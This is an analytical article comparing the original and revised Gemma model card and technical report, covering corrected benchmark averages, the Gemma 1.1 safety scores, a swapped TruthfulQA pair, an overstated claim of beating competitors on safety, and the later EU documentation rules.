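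## How the model card and technical report were rewritten

Google revised the Gemma model card and technical report in April 2024. It added safety scores for Gemma 1.1 to the model card but kept nearly all of February's text on data, testing and risks. In the technical report, it put the new models' results in the main tables and moved the old models' results to an appendix. One pair of scores differs between the two documents, which affects whether the 2B or the 7B model appears to have improved at avoiding common misconceptions.

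### What changed on the card

The February text of Google's *Gemma Model Card* survives in a third-party copy of the page for the 7B base model, which can be compared with the card for Gemma 1.1 2B. Because the older page describes a base model and the newer one a chat model, some differences, such as the section on formatting conversations, may have nothing to do with the update.

The release notes, the table pairing each base model with its 1.1 counterpart, and the separate safety tables for 1.0 and 1.1 clearly belong to the update. In February, Google printed a single safety table on the base model's page without saying which models it had tested. The 1.1 card lists the same numbers under "Gemma 1.0 IT", so they are scores for the instruction-tuned models, not the base models.

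That matters because instruction tuning can change such scores a lot. On BBQ Ambig, a test of social bias, *RecurrentGemma* reports 95.9 for the 9B base model and 67.1 for the instruction-tuned version. Google's page for the Gemma 7B base model still shows the unlabelled table, without the 1.1 results.

Google also corrected the averages in the table of general benchmarks, but not in every copy of the card. The copy on its developer site has slightly different figures (Google, 2024).

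| Where the average appears | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| February card | 54.0 | 56.4 |
| Card on Google's developer site | 44.9 | 56.4 |
| Gemma 1.1 card and current 7B base card | 45.0 | 56.9 |
| Recalculated from the 18 scores | 45.0 | 56.9 |

The February model card gave the 2B model an average score of 54.0, which made it look almost as capable as the 7B Gemma model. The 17 scores printed on the card average only 47.5. The card also listed 59.7 for the 2B model on SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, where later versions give 49.7, and it left out the score for Natural Questions. Neither error explains the 54.0, since the 47.5 average already reflects both. In the March version of *Gemma*, 54.0 is the average for Mistral 7B, so someone probably copied the wrong column.

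The 1.1 card also corrects several February code examples that could not run, one of them because of a missing quotation mark. One example, though, still loads the tokenizer from the old 2B chat model.

### What Google left unchanged

The revised model card describes the training data, filtering, intended uses, limitations and risks in almost the same words as the original. The passage on filtering still misprints "safety" as "safely". Google also kept the statement that "these models" were trained on six trillion tokens, though according to the technical report this is true only of the 7B model.

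The account of safety testing did not change either. It describes red-teaming by several teams, who deliberately tried to make the model produce harmful output, and lists four areas of evaluation: harmful content, unfair treatment of social groups, memorization of training data, and dangerous capabilities such as help with chemical or biological weapons. Google says the results fall within "acceptable thresholds" for its internal policies, but gives neither the thresholds nor the results.

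Because this text dates from February, it cannot show whether Google repeated the tests for Gemma 1.1. Google could reasonably have skipped some of them, since a model's information about weapons comes mostly from base training and the base models were the same. But how readily a model outputs that information depends strongly on the later training, which Gemma 1.1 revised. *RecurrentGemma* states that an independent team evaluated the final models for ethics and safety before release. The Gemma 1.1 card has no comparable statement.

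### The ten safety benchmarks

The new scores are the card's main evidence on the safety of Gemma 1.1. Google did not mark on the card whether higher or lower scores are better, so the directions below come from *RecurrentGemma*, which uses the same ten benchmarks. The 1.0 scores come from the card.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Better | 2B: 1.0 → 1.1 | 7B: 1.0 → 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicity | Toxic language when continuing a text | Lower | 6.86 → 7.03 | 7.90 → 8.04 |
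| BOLD | Bias in text about different groups of people | Higher | 45.57 → 47.76 | 49.08 → 45.2 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Preference between more and less stereotyped sentences | Higher | 45.82 → 45.89 | 51.33 → 49.67 |
| BBQ Ambig | Questions about people when the passage does not give the answer | Higher | 62.58 → 58.97 | 92.54 → 86.06 |
| BBQ Disambig | The same kind of question when the passage gives the answer | Higher | 54.62 → 53.90 | 71.99 → 85.08 |
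| Winogender | Working out whom a gendered pronoun refers to | Higher | 51.25 → 50.14 | 54.17 → 57.64 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | Higher | 44.84 → 44.24 | 31.81 → 45.34 |
| Winobias 1_2 | Pronouns in sentences about occupations, apparently the type that needs general knowledge | Higher | 56.12 → 55.93 | 59.09 → 59.22 |
| Winobias 2_2 | The same, apparently the type that grammar alone can settle | Higher | 91.10 → 89.46 | 92.23 → 89.2 |
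| Toxigen | Toxicity towards minority groups | Lower | 29.77 → 29.64 | 39.59 → 38.75 |

The BOLD score for the Gemma 1.1 7B model is blank on both the model card and the developer site. The April revision of *Gemma* reports it as 45.2, almost four points below the 1.0 score.

By these directions, the 7B model improved on five benchmarks and got worse on five, while the 2B model improved on three and got worse on seven. Most of the 2B model's changes are under two points and Google published no margins of error, so the 2B model arguably barely changed.

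*RecurrentGemma* marks higher CrowS-Pairs scores as better, which is questionable. As originally designed, the benchmark measures how often a model prefers the more stereotyped of two sentences, so the ideal score is 50, which means no overall preference. If Google scored it that way, the 7B model's move from 51.33 to 49.67 is a tiny improvement rather than a decline.

The largest undisputed changes are in the 7B model's two BBQ scores, which moved in opposite directions. Suppose a passage describes an older and a younger colleague setting up a printer, and the question is which one found it difficult. The right answer is "can't tell" if the passage contains no further information. If another sentence describes the younger colleague getting stuck, the right answer is the younger colleague. A model that often answers "can't tell" will do well on the first version and badly on the second.

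Gemma 1.1 7B seems to give a definite answer more often than the original did. Its errors fell from 28% to 15% when the passage gave the answer, but rose from about 7% to 14% when it did not. This change may help someone who wants answers drawn from a document but hurt someone screening job applications. The scores don't show whether the extra wrong guesses followed stereotypes, because Google did not report BBQ's separate measure for that. A greater tendency to answer also doesn't explain the results of the 2B model, which got worse on both kinds of question.

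These results are compatible with the higher safety win rates from Google's human study, because the raters compared whole answers, while BBQ checks which of a few set answers a model picks. A model can get better at responding to harmful requests and still guess more often on ambiguous questions like the one about the colleagues and the printer. Mistral, for example, scored 97.53 on BBQ Ambig, higher than any Gemma model here, but Google's raters still preferred Gemma's answers on safety.

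The new training may have caused both changes. If raters generally liked direct answers, the reward model would have scored them higher, and the policy could have become more direct where it should have held back. Google has not published a test of this.

### The TruthfulQA discrepancy

The card and the March version of *Gemma* give the same two TruthfulQA scores for Gemma 1.0, but the appendix added in April swaps them.

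| Source of the 1.0 scores | 2B: 1.0 → 1.1 | 7B: 1.0 → 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model card and March report | 44.84 → 44.24 (−0.6) | 31.81 → 45.34 (+13.5) |
| April appendix | 31.81 → 44.24 (+12.4) | 44.84 → 45.34 (+0.5) |

An outside test of the old 2B model supports the card. *Gemmalpaca-2B*, Hugging Face user mlabonne's page for a model fine-tuned from Gemma, reports a TruthfulQA score of 47.64 for Gemma 1.0 2B IT. That is within three points of 44.84 and almost sixteen points above 31.81. Differences in prompts or software could easily explain the smaller gap but are unlikely to explain the larger one.

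The comparison assumes that Google and mlabonne scored TruthfulQA similarly. Google used the MC2 version, which measures how much probability a model assigns to the true answers in a list of true and false ones. The suite mlabonne used normally uses the same method.

The 7B model's score of 31.81 is less certain. *Gemma* also includes a Hugging Face test in which Gemma 7B, apparently the base model, scored 44.8. If both figures are right, instruction tuning lowered the 7B model's score by 13 points, which would be odd because it raised the score of every comparable model here. In mlabonne's test, the 2B model went from 39.96 to 47.64, and *RecurrentGemma* reports gains of 7.6 and 9.1 points for its two sizes.

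So the appendix is probably wrong about the 2B model, but the card may also be wrong about the 7B. The score of 31.81 could be a faulty result that belongs to neither model, in which case most or all of the 7B model's 13.5-point gain, the largest in the table, would be an error. An independent MC2 score for Gemma 1.0 7B IT would be the best check. Until one is available, the gain is weak support for Google's claim of better factuality.

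The documents do agree on the new models. Both sizes of Gemma 1.1 score about 45, a few points below Mistral's 48.54.

### Three versions of the technical report

Google posted *Gemma* on arXiv on 13 March 2024 and revised it on 10 and 16 April. The first revision put the Gemma 1.1 results in the main text and the 1.0 results in an appendix, but the prose still gave the old win rates beside a table of the new ones. The figures match in the 16 April version. The revised report no longer names the older training algorithm.

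The revised report also gives the 2B model's training data as three trillion tokens, up from two trillion in the March version. Google had not changed the base model's weights, so this must be a correction and not extra training. Anyone using the March figure to judge how much the model had learned from its data would have underestimated the data by a third.

Google also changed some of the scores for Mistral, which affects a claim in the report's conclusion. There the Gemma Team wrote that its models "outperform competitors on 6 standard safety benchmarks", and the sentence stayed the same while the results around it changed. Counting with *RecurrentGemma*'s directions gives these totals out of ten:

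| Results | 2B beats Mistral on | 7B beats Mistral on |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.0, March version | 6 | 5 |
| Gemma 1.0, April appendix | 4 | 5 |
| Gemma 1.1, April main text | 5 | 5 |

In March, the claim was true only of the 2B model, but in April neither model wins on six benchmarks. The claim can still be defended if a win by either size counts. Both sizes beat Mistral on RealToxicity, CrowS-Pairs, Winobias 2_2 and Toxigen, the 2B also wins on BOLD, and the 7B also wins on BBQ Disambig. Mistral beats both on the other four benchmarks. The word "competitors" also overstates the comparison, because Mistral is the only other model in the safety table.

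Gemma still wins on CrowS-Pairs if the ideal score is 50, because Mistral's 32.76 is much further from 50 than either Gemma score. The TruthfulQA discrepancy does not affect the April counts, since Mistral's score is higher than all the Gemma scores in question. In the same sentence, the report also claims better results in human comparisons, which is wrong for the 2B model on following instructions.

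The Gemma Team also kept its judgment that releasing the models would have a "negligible effect" on the overall risk from AI. It argued that people already had access to more capable systems, so a small model would add little danger. This argument does not depend on the benchmark scores, and there was little reason to revisit it because the update left the base models unchanged. But it concerns only how Gemma's capabilities compare with those of other systems, so it is not evidence that Gemma 1.1 behaves safely. The report acknowledges that releasing open weights is irreversible and that their harms are "not yet well defined".

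### What European rules now ask for

The European Union published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with its AI Act, in July 2025, more than a year after Gemma 1.1. Developers who sign it agree to update a model's documentation when they release a new version and to keep earlier versions for ten years after the model goes on the market, but they do not have to publish any of it. The European Commission's guidelines set a rough threshold for general-purpose models at 10^23 operations of training computation. A standard estimate, six operations per parameter for each training token, gives about 3 × 10^23 for Gemma 7B and less than half the threshold for Gemma 2B, so probably only the larger model would count. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The Act exempts most open-source models from these documentation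 duties, but Gemma 1.1 would not qualify because its terms restrict use. Gemma 4 might qualify, since Google has moved to the Apache 2.0 licence.
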